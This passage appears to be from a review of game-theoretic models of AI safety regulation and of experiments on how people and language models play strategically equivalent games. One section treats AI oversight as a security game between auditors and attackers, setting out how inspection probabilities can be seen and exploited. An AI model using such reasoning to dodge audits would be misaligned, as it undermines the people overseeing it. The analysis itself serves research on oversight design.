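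One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward is large enough, regulators do better by enforcing while developers are unsafe, and enforcement gives developers a reason to be safe. But once developers are safe, regulators have no one to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe systems return. With a reward of 2 and users who always trust, the formulas in Alalawi and colleagues' paper imply that the shares of safe developers and enforcing regulators cycle around two-thirds and one-third, respectively. The paper also lists a stable state in which users trust, developers are safe and no regulator enforces. This looks like a mistake, since a developer could then save 0.5 by dropping safety without risking a fine.

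### Letting users see the regulator's record

Under the second remedy, users decide whether to trust after seeing whether the regulator enforces. A discerning user trusts only if it does. The regulator would now lose its funding of 4 if it didn't enforce, so it enforces, developers make safe systems to avoid the fine, and users trust. This state is stable if enforcement costs less than the funding it brings and safety costs less than the fine. In the simulations of Alalawi and colleagues, the remedy works when enforcement costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5.

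This version differs from the one that rewards regulators only in what users know. A discerning user gets the same payoff as a trusting user when the regulator enforces, and the same as a refusing user when it doesn't. The good state remains stable even if we set the reward to zero, as in the original version, so observation alone is enough to reverse the prediction.

However, a user who can see the record has four possible plans, and the model includes only two, being discerning and always refusing. One of the plans it omits is always trusting. When every regulator enforces, a user who always trusts does as well as a discerning one, and does better if a few regulators stop enforcing while developers are still safe, so such users could spread. A new calculation from the payoffs above shows that once they exceed seven-eighths of all users, a regulator does better by not enforcing, because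 it then keeps more than 3.5 of its 4 in funding.

Working backwards through the game tree raises the same doubt. If an unsafe system still gives users a payoff of 0.8, their threat to refuse an unregulated system is empty, so the regulator has no reason to enforce. If unsafe systems harm users, the threat is credible only if developers also see the regulator's record and would respond to lax enforcement by cutting corners. If developers don't see the record, a user who observes a lapse has no reason to think the system is less safe. So the finding that discerning users solve the problem, whether or not unsafe systems harm them, depends on a plan the table leaves out.

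The omission also explains the odd result that giving users information lowers adoption when enforcement is expensive and unsafe systems are still useful. In the model, informed users have to refuse unregulated systems that they would be better off using.

### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models one user and one developer interacting for ten rounds, with a fixed fine on unsafe developers in place of a regulator. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of three plans that start with adopting and checking, then stop adopting if the system is unsafe. Under one of these plans, users check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds, which is what the paper means by trust. Under another, they check less after three unsafe rounds.

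Checking gives developers a reason to be safe because an unsafe developer sells to a checking user only once in ten rounds. With a fine of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 per round from users who always adopt and 0.39 from users who check, while a safe developer earns 3.5 from both. If every user either always adopts or checks, these figures imply that being safe is more profitable when at least about 11% of users check.

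When unsafe systems harm users, an outcome where users refuse to adopt and developers build unsafe systems is always stable. When unsafe systems are still useful to users and the fine is less than the cost of safety, everyone adopting unsafe systems is stable. Everyone adopting safe systems without checking is stable only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

In one set of simulations, the fine was 0.1 and safety cost 0.5. Developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them and adoption collapsed. But by the paper's own condition, universal safe adoption isn't stable with such a small fine. If checking has any cost, users who never check do slightly better among safe developers and should gradually replace the rest, so a low checking cost may only delay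 the breakdown of safe adoption.

The predictions also depend on how the players learn. Bashir and colleagues simulated agents that learn by trial and error, using the same payoff table but different rates of experimentation. When checking lowered a user's payoff by 2, developers became unsafe if agents tried a random plan 1% of the time, but 56% of developers were safe if agents did so 10% of the time. With more experimentation, some users always keep checking.

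The prediction also depends on when developers can change their safety level. In the model, they choose one level for all ten rounds. If they could choose again each round, a developer could gain 0.4 by being safe for nine rounds and unsafe in the last, even against a user who checks every round. If users foresaw this, cooperation would unravel from the last round back to the first, as it did in the trading model with a known end. A fine above 0.5 prevents this.

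### Commentators who check for everyone

In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), users get their information from commentators, such as journalists, who investigate either developers or regulators. Users, developers and regulators get the same payoffs from each outcome as before, so the model isolates the effect of what users observe. The table shows the best stable outcome when unsafe systems harm users, enforcement costs 0.5 and commentators report accurately.

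| What users learn before deciding | Regulators | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | don't enforce | unsafe | refuse |
| Whether the regulator enforces | enforce | safe | trust |
| Whether the system is safe | don't enforce | safe | trust |

If the press investigates developers and users learn whether the system itself is safe, an unsafe developer sells nothing and no regulator is needed. This is the trust game in which the developer moves first and users observe the move. If the press investigates the regulator and users learn only about the regulator, enforcement is still necessary.

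Commentators can also be careless. An uninformed recommendation is wrong with probability p, and a commentator gains b for a correct recommendation and loses c for a wrong one. If users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than p(b + c). With p = 1/2, b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is 3. Balabanova and colleagues find that when the reputational stakes are too low, accurate reporting collapses and more developers become unsafe.

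### A general developer and a specialist

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model players who move in a fixed order instead of evolving populations. The regulator announces minimum safety levels. A general developer then builds a model, and a specialist sees it and adapts it for a field such as medicine. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's performance and safety.

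In the paper's main example, performance and safety don't affect each other's cost, so we can look at safety alone. Each firm receives half the final level of safety as revenue, and adding an amount a costs a². A firm therefore gains a/2 − a² from its own addition, which is highest at a = 0.25. Without regulation, both firms add 0.25, safety reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

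Now suppose the specialist must bring safety to at least 0.4. This minimum lowers the product's safety, even though the product already exceeds it. If the general developer adds nothing, the specialist has to provide the whole 0.4 to sell the product. The general developer then gets 0.2, which is more than 0.1875. So it adds nothing, safety falls to 0.4, and the specialist gets 0.04. Any minimum from just above 0.375 to just below 0.5 has this effect.

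Laufer and colleagues study games with quadratic costs in which both firms would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. They prove that some weak minimum backfires in every such game, provided that improving performance or safety doesn't raise the cost of improving the other beyond a certain limit. A minimum on the general developer alone doesn't backfire, and stricter minimums on both firms can benefit both. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each adds 0.5 and gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Without the rule, the specialist would add only 0.25 whatever it had promised, so regulation provides a commitment that the firms lack.

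The backfiring result depends heavily on the order of moves. The paper analyses only the first row below, and the other rows are new calculations using its formulas.

| Order of moves | Safety without a minimum | Safety with a minimum of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| General developer, then specialist | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Simultaneous, specialist fixes its addition | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simultaneous, specialist fixes the final level | 0.25 | 0.4 |
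| Specialist first, minimum on the final product | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Specialist first, minimum on its own work | 0.5 | 0.65 |

If the firms choose simultaneously how much to add, the general developer can't make the specialist add more by adding less itself, so the rule has no effect. If the specialist instead fixes the final level, the general developer gets the same revenue whatever it does and adds nothing even without a rule, so the minimum helps. The two descriptions of the specialist's choice are interchangeable only if the specialist sees the base model first.

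If the specialist moves first, the rule's effect depends on what the minimum applies to. A minimum on the final product lets the specialist leave all the work to the general developer, so the rule still backfires, but with the specialist as the free rider. A minimum on the specialist's own work makes it add 0.4, and the general developer then adds its usual 0.25. Timing also matters, because safety would stay at 0.5 if the rule came as a surprise after the general developer had invested.

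### Auditors and attackers

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game. A defender with limited resources commits to inspecting targets at random, with set probabilities. An attacker sees those probabilities, but not which targets will be inspected, and picks one to attack. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used such games to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues would use them to decide which training data to recheck, where to send reviewers and which AI models to trust with which tasks.

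An invented example, not taken from the paper, shows when the order matters. One reviewer can cover either medicine or coding. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker in medicine and 1 in coding, and the auditor loses the same amount. If the reviewer covers medicine with probability m, the attacker expects 4(1 − m) from attacking medicine and m from attacking coding. The auditor does best by setting m to 80%, which makes these equal and gives an average loss of 0.8.

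| What each side sees | Auditor's average loss |
|---|---|
| Attacker sees the probabilities | 0.8 |
| Neither sees anything | 0.8 |
| Attacker sees the day's assignment | 1 |
| Auditor sees the target first | 0 |

Publishing the probabilities makes no difference here, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Revealing the actual assignment does matter, and reversing the order of moves eliminates the loss.

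Kim and colleagues assume that attackers see the whole plan. They concede that this is rarely true, but defend the assumption as conservative because a plan that withstands leaks should also do well without them. This is right when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, but it can fail when an audit is meant to deter. In the earlier inspection game, committing to inspect slightly more than 60% of the time was worth almost 44 to the user only because the developer knew about the commitment. If the developer didn't know and built an unsafe system, the same plan would give the user about −46.

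They also let the attacker stand for nature, meaning unplanned failures. Such failures don't respond to inspections, though. If failures in the example were equally likely in both fields, always covering medicine would reduce the average loss to 0.5, while the 80% plan would leave it at 0.8.

### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game of Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of GPT-4o, or three of Mistral Large, took the roles of user, developer and regulator and chose without communicating. The researchers used the payoffs above, varying the cost of enforcement (0.5 or 5), the value of an unsafe system to the user (−0.4 or 0.8) and the reward for catching unsafe developers. Games lasted one round or ten. The table summarises the one-round results. A "good outcome" means that the user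 trusts, the system is safe and the regulator enforces.

| Users can condition on the record? | Cost of enforcing | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | Users trust only if unsafe systems are still useful | Users mostly refuse | Much like GPT-4o |
| No | 5 | Same, with mostly unsafe developers | Users mostly refuse | Mostly the good outcome |
| Yes | 0.5 | Good outcome | More trust and compliance | Refusal, unsafe, no enforcement |
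| Yes | 5 | Good outcome fails to take hold | More trust and compliance | Refusal, unsafe, no enforcement |

Conditional trust moved GPT-4o and Mistral Large in opposite directions. GPT-4o fits the prediction when enforcement is cheap, and Mistral Large fits better when enforcement is expensive and unsafe systems harm users. Each model's choices were much the same at both enforcement costs, so these matches provide little evidence about whether either model was following the incentives.

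Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to trust when enforcement was expensive, even when they couldn't condition on the record and an unsafe system was worth 0.8. This departure from theory is hard to justify, because trusting then gives at least 0.8 and refusing gives 0, whatever the others do. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data. Both models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

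When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the ten rounds went on, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in the version where trust is conditional, enforcement is cheap and unsafe systems are harmful. The most common result was still that the user refused, the developer built an unsafe system and the regulator did not enforce, although the evolutionary model predicts the good outcome under these conditions.

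Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with a fourth model as commentator. As the theory predicts, regulators didn't enforce when the commentator investigated developers. They also mostly didn't enforce when it investigated regulators, which the paper counts as a departure from theory. However, a sample prompt in the paper sets the cost of enforcement at 5, more than the 4 a regulator could gain from it. If all the tests used that figure, the regulators may have been following their payoffs.

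In the one-round games of Buscemi and colleagues, the models decided in isolation, so the user chose without seeing what the regulator had done. Conditional trust was represented only by different numbers in the payoff table. The experiment therefore tests how the two models respond to a table that summarises an observation, and they might have behaved differently if the user had seen the regulator's record first.

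## How people play games that are equivalent on paper

The users, developers and regulators in these models are people, who may play strategically equivalent game trees differently. In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether anyone could find two trees with the same payoff table that a reasonable group of people would play differently, and whether the differences would follow from recognisable features of the trees. Experiments have shown that people do play some equivalent games differently. Kreps's second question is harder to answer because no single explanation fits all the results.

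### Knowing the order but not the moves

Game theory treats the order of unobserved moves as irrelevant. Rapoport (1997) tested this in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* by telling players their place in the order but not what earlier players had chosen.

In one experiment, 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each requested points from a common pool of uncertain size. If the requests totaled no more than the pool, everyone got what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody got anything. The table shows the average requests when the pool was equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1,000. The second row comes from an earlier experiment at the same university.

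| Position in the order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players know only their position | 182 | 164 | 154 | 117 | 121 |
| Players also see earlier requests | 205 | 170 | 150 | 115 | 125 |

A player whose request is visible can ask for a lot, because the others have to adapt to it. Students who played early behaved as though they had some of this advantage even when their requests were invisible, and the later players asked for less.

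The order of moves seems to do more than help people choose among several equilibria, because its effect was clearest when they had no such choice to make. If everyone knows that the pool holds exactly 500, any requests adding up to 500 are an equilibrium, but in that version the requests fell only from 95 to 85, and the trend was not statistically significant. When the pool can hold anything from 0 to 1,000, a player who requests r while the others request R in total gets r(1 − (R + r)/1000) on average, which is highest at r = (1000 − R)/2. If nobody randomises, the only equilibrium in which anyone can expect any points is therefore for all five to request about 167. The clearer effect in this version supports the more troubling of Rapoport's two interpretations, that people infer something from the order of moves that an information set leaves out.

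The effect was weaker when 70 students at the Technion in Israel played a seven-player game. Each player could keep 6 shekels or contribute them, and everyone received 12 shekels if at least four players contributed. In theory, if players could see earlier moves, the first three would keep their money and leave the last four to contribute. When students could not see earlier moves, they contributed 19% of the time in the first three positions and 39% of the time in the last three (Rapoport assigned nobody to the fourth). Each student also played two pairs of consecutive games, moving early in one game of each pair and late in the other. Students made the same choice in both games in 66% of these pairs, and changed their choice in the predicted direction in only 28%.

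Rapoport's last experiment, with 36 students at Baylor University, was a pure coordination problem. Three players each chose one of three options and got nothing unless they all matched. Each option paid $10 to one player, $6 to another and $2 to the third, and each player had a different favourite. If the order of moves didn't matter, players should have chosen the first mover's favourite a third of the time. They chose it 63% of the time, but individuals varied widely, and only 14 of the 36 chose it in at least 17 of their 20 rounds.

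### The same game as a table and as a tree

In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994) showed some people a table and others a tree, using two-person problems with the same equilibrium outcomes in both forms. To their surprise, the presentation mattered most in the simplest games, where people should have seen through it most easily. People were much more likely to use and fear empty threats when they saw the problem as a single stage. "Withhold, restrict" in the release game depends on such a threat. The finding suggests that a regulator's empty threat is more likely to work if both sides think of their choices as simultaneous.

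In 2000, Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and Michael LePore reported that people cooperated more when games were shown as trees than as equivalent tables. They attributed this to players being able to read the intention behind a move they see someone make. In the trust game drawn as a tree, a developer who gets to move knows that the user could have refused but took a risk instead, while a developer choosing from the table doesn't know whether the user has taken any risk.

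Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, studied trees whose payoff tables have two rows and two columns, like the trust game's. They found that people who saw the tree were consistently more likely than people who saw the table to leave the other player a choice that mattered. They ruled out differences in people's ability to work backwards, in the prominence of their feelings about the other player's payoff, and in how much they stood to gain by choosing well as explanations.

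In the trust game, leaving the developer such a choice means trusting it. This result suggests that the tree makes refusal less common. An analyst might have expected the opposite, since the tree shows plainly what the developer will be tempted to do. The result is also hard to explain by intentions alone, because a first mover hasn't yet seen anything to interpret. First movers would have to be counting on the other player to recognise the good intentions behind their move.

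### Stating a plan in advance

Many experiments use the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each person states how they would respond to every possible move before seeing what the other player does. This yields much more data. In one game with 66 pairs of players, only five first movers passed the decision to the second player. If the second players had responded only to actual moves, the experimenters would have recorded five responses instead of 66.

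If people treated equivalent games alike, they would make the same choices under the strategy method as under the direct-response method. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 comparisons and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed evidence in nine. Brandts and Charness had found no difference in an earlier experiment on responses to kind and unkind moves. Counting studies this way is crude. Some were too small to detect anything but a large difference, though some of the differences found were large.

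| Response | Stated in advance | After seeing the move |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount returned in a trust experiment | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Share punishing a selfish choice when this was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Share punishing an unfavourable choice after a misleading message | 28% | 56% |
| Share punishing an unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |

The trust experiment, by Marco Casari and Timothy Cason, is the closest to the running example. Each player started with 10, and the first could keep it or pass all of it on, in which case the second received 50 and decided how much to return. The first player therefore gained by passing the money on if the second returned more than 10. The average return was more than 10 when second players responded to an actual move, but less than 10 when they planned ahead. An analyst who estimated the payoffs from stated plans would therefore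 wrongly predict that first players who pass the money on lose money on average when second players respond to an actual move.

The punishment results are hard to reconcile with those of Schotter and colleagues. In the experiment with cheap punishment, punishing cut the other player's payoff from 10 marks to −4 and the punisher's own from 7 to 5. Punishing therefore meant carrying out what game theory would call an empty threat, and people did this less when they planned ahead. Yet Schotter and colleagues found empty threats more common in one-stage games. One possible reason is that people using the strategy method still have to say what they would do after a selfish move, while people choosing from a table do not. People reading a table may pick a threatening plan without noticing that carrying it out would lower their own payoff.

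### Payoffs that leave something out

In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, Chen and Schonger conclude from these comparisons that the two methods tend to give different results in simple games with moral content, such as trust and punishment, and similar or mixed results in more complicated games about markets or firms. They argue that two versions of a game can have the same monetary payoffs but differ in other things that players care about.

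Their example is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 50 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither player gets anything. Suppose the proposer can offer only 10 or 25, and the responder values the pride of never having agreed to the low offer at 5. A responder who actually faces an offer of 10 accepts it, because 10 is more than 5. The proposer foresees this and offers 10.

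Now suppose the responder has to state a plan in advance and expects the low offer with probability p. Planning to accept anything is worth 10p + 25(1 − p). Planning to accept only 25 is worth 5 + 25(1 − p), which is more if p is below 1/2. A proposer who expects this second plan offers 25, so the responder is proud of planning to refuse a low offer but never has to refuse one. The split changes from 40 and 10 to 25 each, although the money at every ending is the same in both versions of the game.

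On this account, the players in such experiments don't violate invariance, because the games they are really playing have different payoff tables. This is a fair way to read the evidence, but an analyst can too easily explain almost any difference after the fact by adding a motive. The account also seems to explain some games much better than others. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2019) found that models based on unusual preferences played a negligible role in the games they studied. Limited reasoning in some people and noisy choice in others explained most of the departures from equilibrium.

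### An experiment designed to measure the effect

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game ("take") or continue it ("pass"). The combined payoff grows as the game goes on, but whoever takes gets the larger share. In one six-stage version, player 1 can take at once for payoffs of 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. If player 1 passes, player 2 can take for payoffs of 0.8 and 1.8, in the same order. If player 2 passes too, player 1 can take for 2.6 and 1.6, and so on. At each stage the mover does slightly better by taking than by letting the other player take next. In every Nash equilibrium player 1 therefore takes immediately, but people in that role usually pass.

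García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, compared stated plans with move-by-move play in four centipede games. The results differed in two of the games, where people stopped earlier when they played move by move.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) then reported an experiment designed to find out why. In it, 192 participants at two Californian universities played six centipede games in three ways, always with the same picture of the tree on screen. In a six-stage game, each player has three turns and so eight full plans. Merging plans with the same effect leaves four: take at the first, second or third turn, or always pass.

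| How players choose | Average stage at which the game ends |
|---|---|
| Move by move | 3.859 |
| Full plan (take or pass at all three turns) | 3.861 |
| Reduced plan (one of four) | 4.002 |

Games ended significantly later with reduced plans than with full plans or move-by-move play, which had almost the same average ending point. Participants always played move by move last, because doing so reveals how games end. Order can't explain the gap between full and reduced plans, since half the sessions began with full plans and half with reduced plans.

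The gap is small, however. Choosing from reduced plans delayed the end of the game by about 0.14 stages. Equilibrium predicts that the game ends at stage 1, about 2.9 stages before the move-by-move average, and that error is twenty times as large as the gap. An analyst of these games therefore has much more reason to worry about the equilibrium prediction than about which equivalent version people played.

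### How a random player counts the options

Two of the experimenters, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey, had predicted the direction of this effect with a cognitive-hierarchy model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, and players at higher levels assume the others are a mixture of all the levels below their own. In Lin and Palfrey's version, players also revise their beliefs about each other's levels as the game goes on.

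A level-0 player who moves through the tree takes at the first turn with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 for one who picks from the four reduced plans. More sophisticated players always allow for the possibility that their opponent is random, so they do better by waiting longer if random opponents pass more often. Four of the eight full plans specify taking at the first turn, so the probability is again 1/2, and the model predicts no difference between full plans and move-by-move play.

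The model fits the averages well, but it predicted the size of the effect much worse. Hu and colleagues had used a pilot study with 16 participants to choose three games in which the effect should be large and three in which it should be small. Compared with move-by-move play, reduced plans delayed the end by 0.118 stages in the games where the effect should be large and by 0.167 stages in those where it should be small. They could account for this pattern by adding noisy choice to the model, but only after fitting the model to the same data.

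In *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, a 2026 reply, Battigalli traces the predicted differences to the assumption about how level-0 players behave. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. Player 2 then chooses c or d and, after c, chooses a or b. Both players get 7 if player 2 chooses c and then a, and 0 otherwise. A level-0 player 2, choosing at random at each move, chooses c and then a with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so continuing is worth 7/4 to player 1, who therefore stops. Merging player 2's two moves into a single choice among three options raises this probability to 1/3, so continuing is worth 7/3 and player 1 continues.

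The full payoff table of the first tree lists four plans for player 2, two of which begin with d. Choosing evenly among the four gives 1/4 again. Battigalli proves that the model's prediction is always the same for a tree and its full table. The prediction changes only when the analyst merges the two plans that begin with d and gives the merged plan the same weight as each of the others, instead of the combined weight of the two.

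This is logically correct, and it narrows the dispute to whether people imagine a careless opponent as choosing evenly among whatever options are shown. Only experiments can answer that. The small effect that Hu and colleagues measured is some evidence that people do imagine opponents this way.

Battigalli's results also show what the model can't explain. If each player moves at most once on any path through the tree, no plans merge, so the model predicts no difference between the tree and the table. It can't account for the differences in Cooper and Van Huyck's games, the trust experiment or the experiment with cheap punishment. Swapping the order of unobserved moves doesn't change its predictions either, so it can't explain why Rapoport's students paid attention to the order.

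The model predicts nearly the same play in both versions of the release game, while subgame perfection does not. A random developer withholds a third of the time in the one-step tree and half the time in the two-step tree, but in both trees half of its releases lack safeguards. A level-1 regulator therefore accepts, since restricting is best only when the chance of missing safeguards is at least 3/4. Developers at level 2 or above expect this and release with safeguards. Changing the tree can therefore greatly change what a refinement predicts while hardly changing what a model of how people reason predicts. The reverse is true in Battigalli's example, where working backwards gives the same answer in both trees.

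### Users, developers and regulators as people

In the trust game each side moves at most once, so the experiments on trees, tables and trust are more relevant to it than the centipede experiment. They suggest that some people will trust even when the equilibrium is to refuse, and that some will repay trust after seeing it. The evidence probably applies better to users than to developers. A participant in a trust experiment returns money to one person who has just taken a risk, while a company sets a level of safety for thousands of customers it never meets. The company's choice is closer to stating a plan in advance, and people returned less when they did that. Chen and Schonger make a similar comparison with drafting a contract, where the parties consider every contingency before any has happened.

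In experiments, people who decide on a punishment in advance tend to be more lenient than people reacting to an actual offence, so a regulator's stated plans may understate how strictly its officials would respond to a real violation. But the punishers in these experiments were usually the injured party and spent their own money. Neither is true of an agency, and its staff may have rules to follow.

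If a developer finishes its system before users sign up, some users may treat its choice as settled even though they can't see it. Rapoport's results still give only limited reason to expect cooperation in the trust game, because the developer gains 15 by betraying a user who relies on the order of moves, whereas nobody could gain from such a betrayal in the coordination game.

Stated plans may still be useful for judging whether a policy has any effect. Brandts and Charness found no case in which a treatment effect observed with the strategy method was absent when people responded to actual moves. Misleading messages, for example, roughly doubled the punishment rate under both methods, although the rates themselves were very different. But Chen and Schonger report from a companion experiment that effects can change sign between the methods. Forecasts of how users will react to an audit or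 a warning are therefore safer when participants receive the audit result or the warning before they choose, as real users would.

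## How language models play games that are equivalent on paper

Most of the experiments on people changed the form of the game, for instance by showing a tree instead of a table, whereas experiments on language models have mostly changed the text. Researchers alter the units of the payoffs, the names of the actions, the surrounding story or the layout of the instructions without changing the payoff table. Any prediction that depends only on the table should stay the same, but the models' behaviour often changes a great deal.

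### Payoff units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models play the same way after such a change. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma set in a criminal interrogation, and each tried to keep its own total penalty low. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Each model played 200 games at each scale, spread over five languages and different mixes of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas.

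| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates would be expected by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the scale labels to see how large it would be. All five models had larger gaps than chance could plausibly explain. The rates changed most at the small scales.

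A model with goals beyond minimising its penalties could reasonably react to their scale. For example, a model that would accept an extra penalty of 1 to avoid betraying its partner should cooperate when the stakes are tiny and defect when they are large. Grok and GPT did the reverse, so a fixed preference for cooperation doesn't explain their behaviour.

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more with the persona "You are selfish" than with "You are cooperative", and for Qwen the difference was 91 points. Han and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may sometimes have read the penalties as rewards, and the Arabic and Chinese prompts even included an instruction to maximise a reward. Read as rewards, the numbers form another prisoner's dilemma with the two actions swapped. The option that the study counts as cooperation would then give 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead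 of 0, depending on the other player's choice, so a selfish player should choose it. If this is what happened, some of the measured "cooperation" is a misreading of the game. Three of the five models are their makers' small, cheap versions, which may misread more often.

### Action labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the names of the actions in the prompt. They tested four open models that are now old, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen2.5. Each model played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and answered without reasoning first. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

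| Prompt | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even though the first prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Their cooperation rate fell to between 36% and 52% when the actions were called Circle and Square. The smallest model was sensitive instead to the name of the game, defecting when the prompt named the famous game and cooperating much more when the same payoffs were presented as an unnamed task.

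Step-by-step reasoning weakened the effect of the labels. When the models reasoned this way, Llama-3 70B almost always defected, even with the original labels. The two Qwen models mostly defected too, though their results varied widely between runs.

The researchers also examined the internal computations of Llama-3 8B. Its earlier layers favour defecting, its later layers shift sharply towards cooperating, and its last layer partly reverses that shift. The late shift occurs when the choices are labelled Cooperate and Defect, but not when they are labelled Circle and Square. By fixing one internal quantity at different values, the researchers could move the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%. This is good evidence that the words themselves affect this model's choice.

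The paper also seems wrong to claim that the size of the last layer's correction tracks how three models play when they reason. The claim counts Llama-3 70B as fully cooperative when it reasons, but in the paper's own results the model defects almost every time.

With neutral labels, the models still often failed to play close to equilibrium. On 48 random two-by-two games, Qwen2.5 72B came close to the equilibrium frequencies in 42% of the games, and Llama-3 70B in none.

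### Stories and social settings

A story changes more of the text than a label does. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 high-stakes stories, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model answered for both sides. The researchers then presented the same games as payoffs alone, with actions called A and B. The table shows how often the models reached the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides defect.

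| Model | Story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 30% |
| Average of the 14 models tested both ways | 29% | 91% |

Only the two older models at the bottom of the table often departed from the equilibrium once the story was removed. GPT-4o also stood out in the prisoner's dilemma run by Kundu and colleagues, where it sometimes cooperated without a similarity signal.

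Adding the numbers to the stories had a much smaller effect, raising equilibrium play by 7.7 points on average across the prisoner's dilemmas and the games of Chicken, in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both sides. Most of the change in the prisoner's dilemmas therefore seems to come from removing the story.

A story and its bare table probably aren't the same game, though. The minister's story mentions a frightened public and weapons that might misfire. A model may care about the people who would suffer, even though the two ministers' payoffs needn't reflect that suffering. It could then be sensible for the model to choose restraint in the story but defect when given only the table. Chen and Schonger made the same point about people whose pride isn't reflected in the money they receive.

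Bare payoffs also made some games harder. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 71% of the stories but 11% of the bare tables. Either match is an equilibrium, and a story may contain hints about which one to expect. The order of the options can also be a hint. In games where the players only need to match, shuffling that order lowered the success rate by 10.5 points on average, though GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only three to six points.

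Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) ran no models for *Same Game, Different Story*. They read cooperation rates off the charts in a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, so the figures need careful handling. Lorè and Heydari had described the same games as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the business version and about 99% in the friendly one. LLaMa-2 went from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5 from 9% to 32%.

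The paper's main result is that friendly wording raises cooperation by an average of 30.7 points across four games. To be cautious, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cut every difference by 30% before averaging. They chose 30% as a stress test, not as an estimate of error. Without the cut, the average is about 44 points. The result is a new calculation from one old experiment, so it isn't a replication, and all three models are several generations out of date.

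### Personas and records of past play

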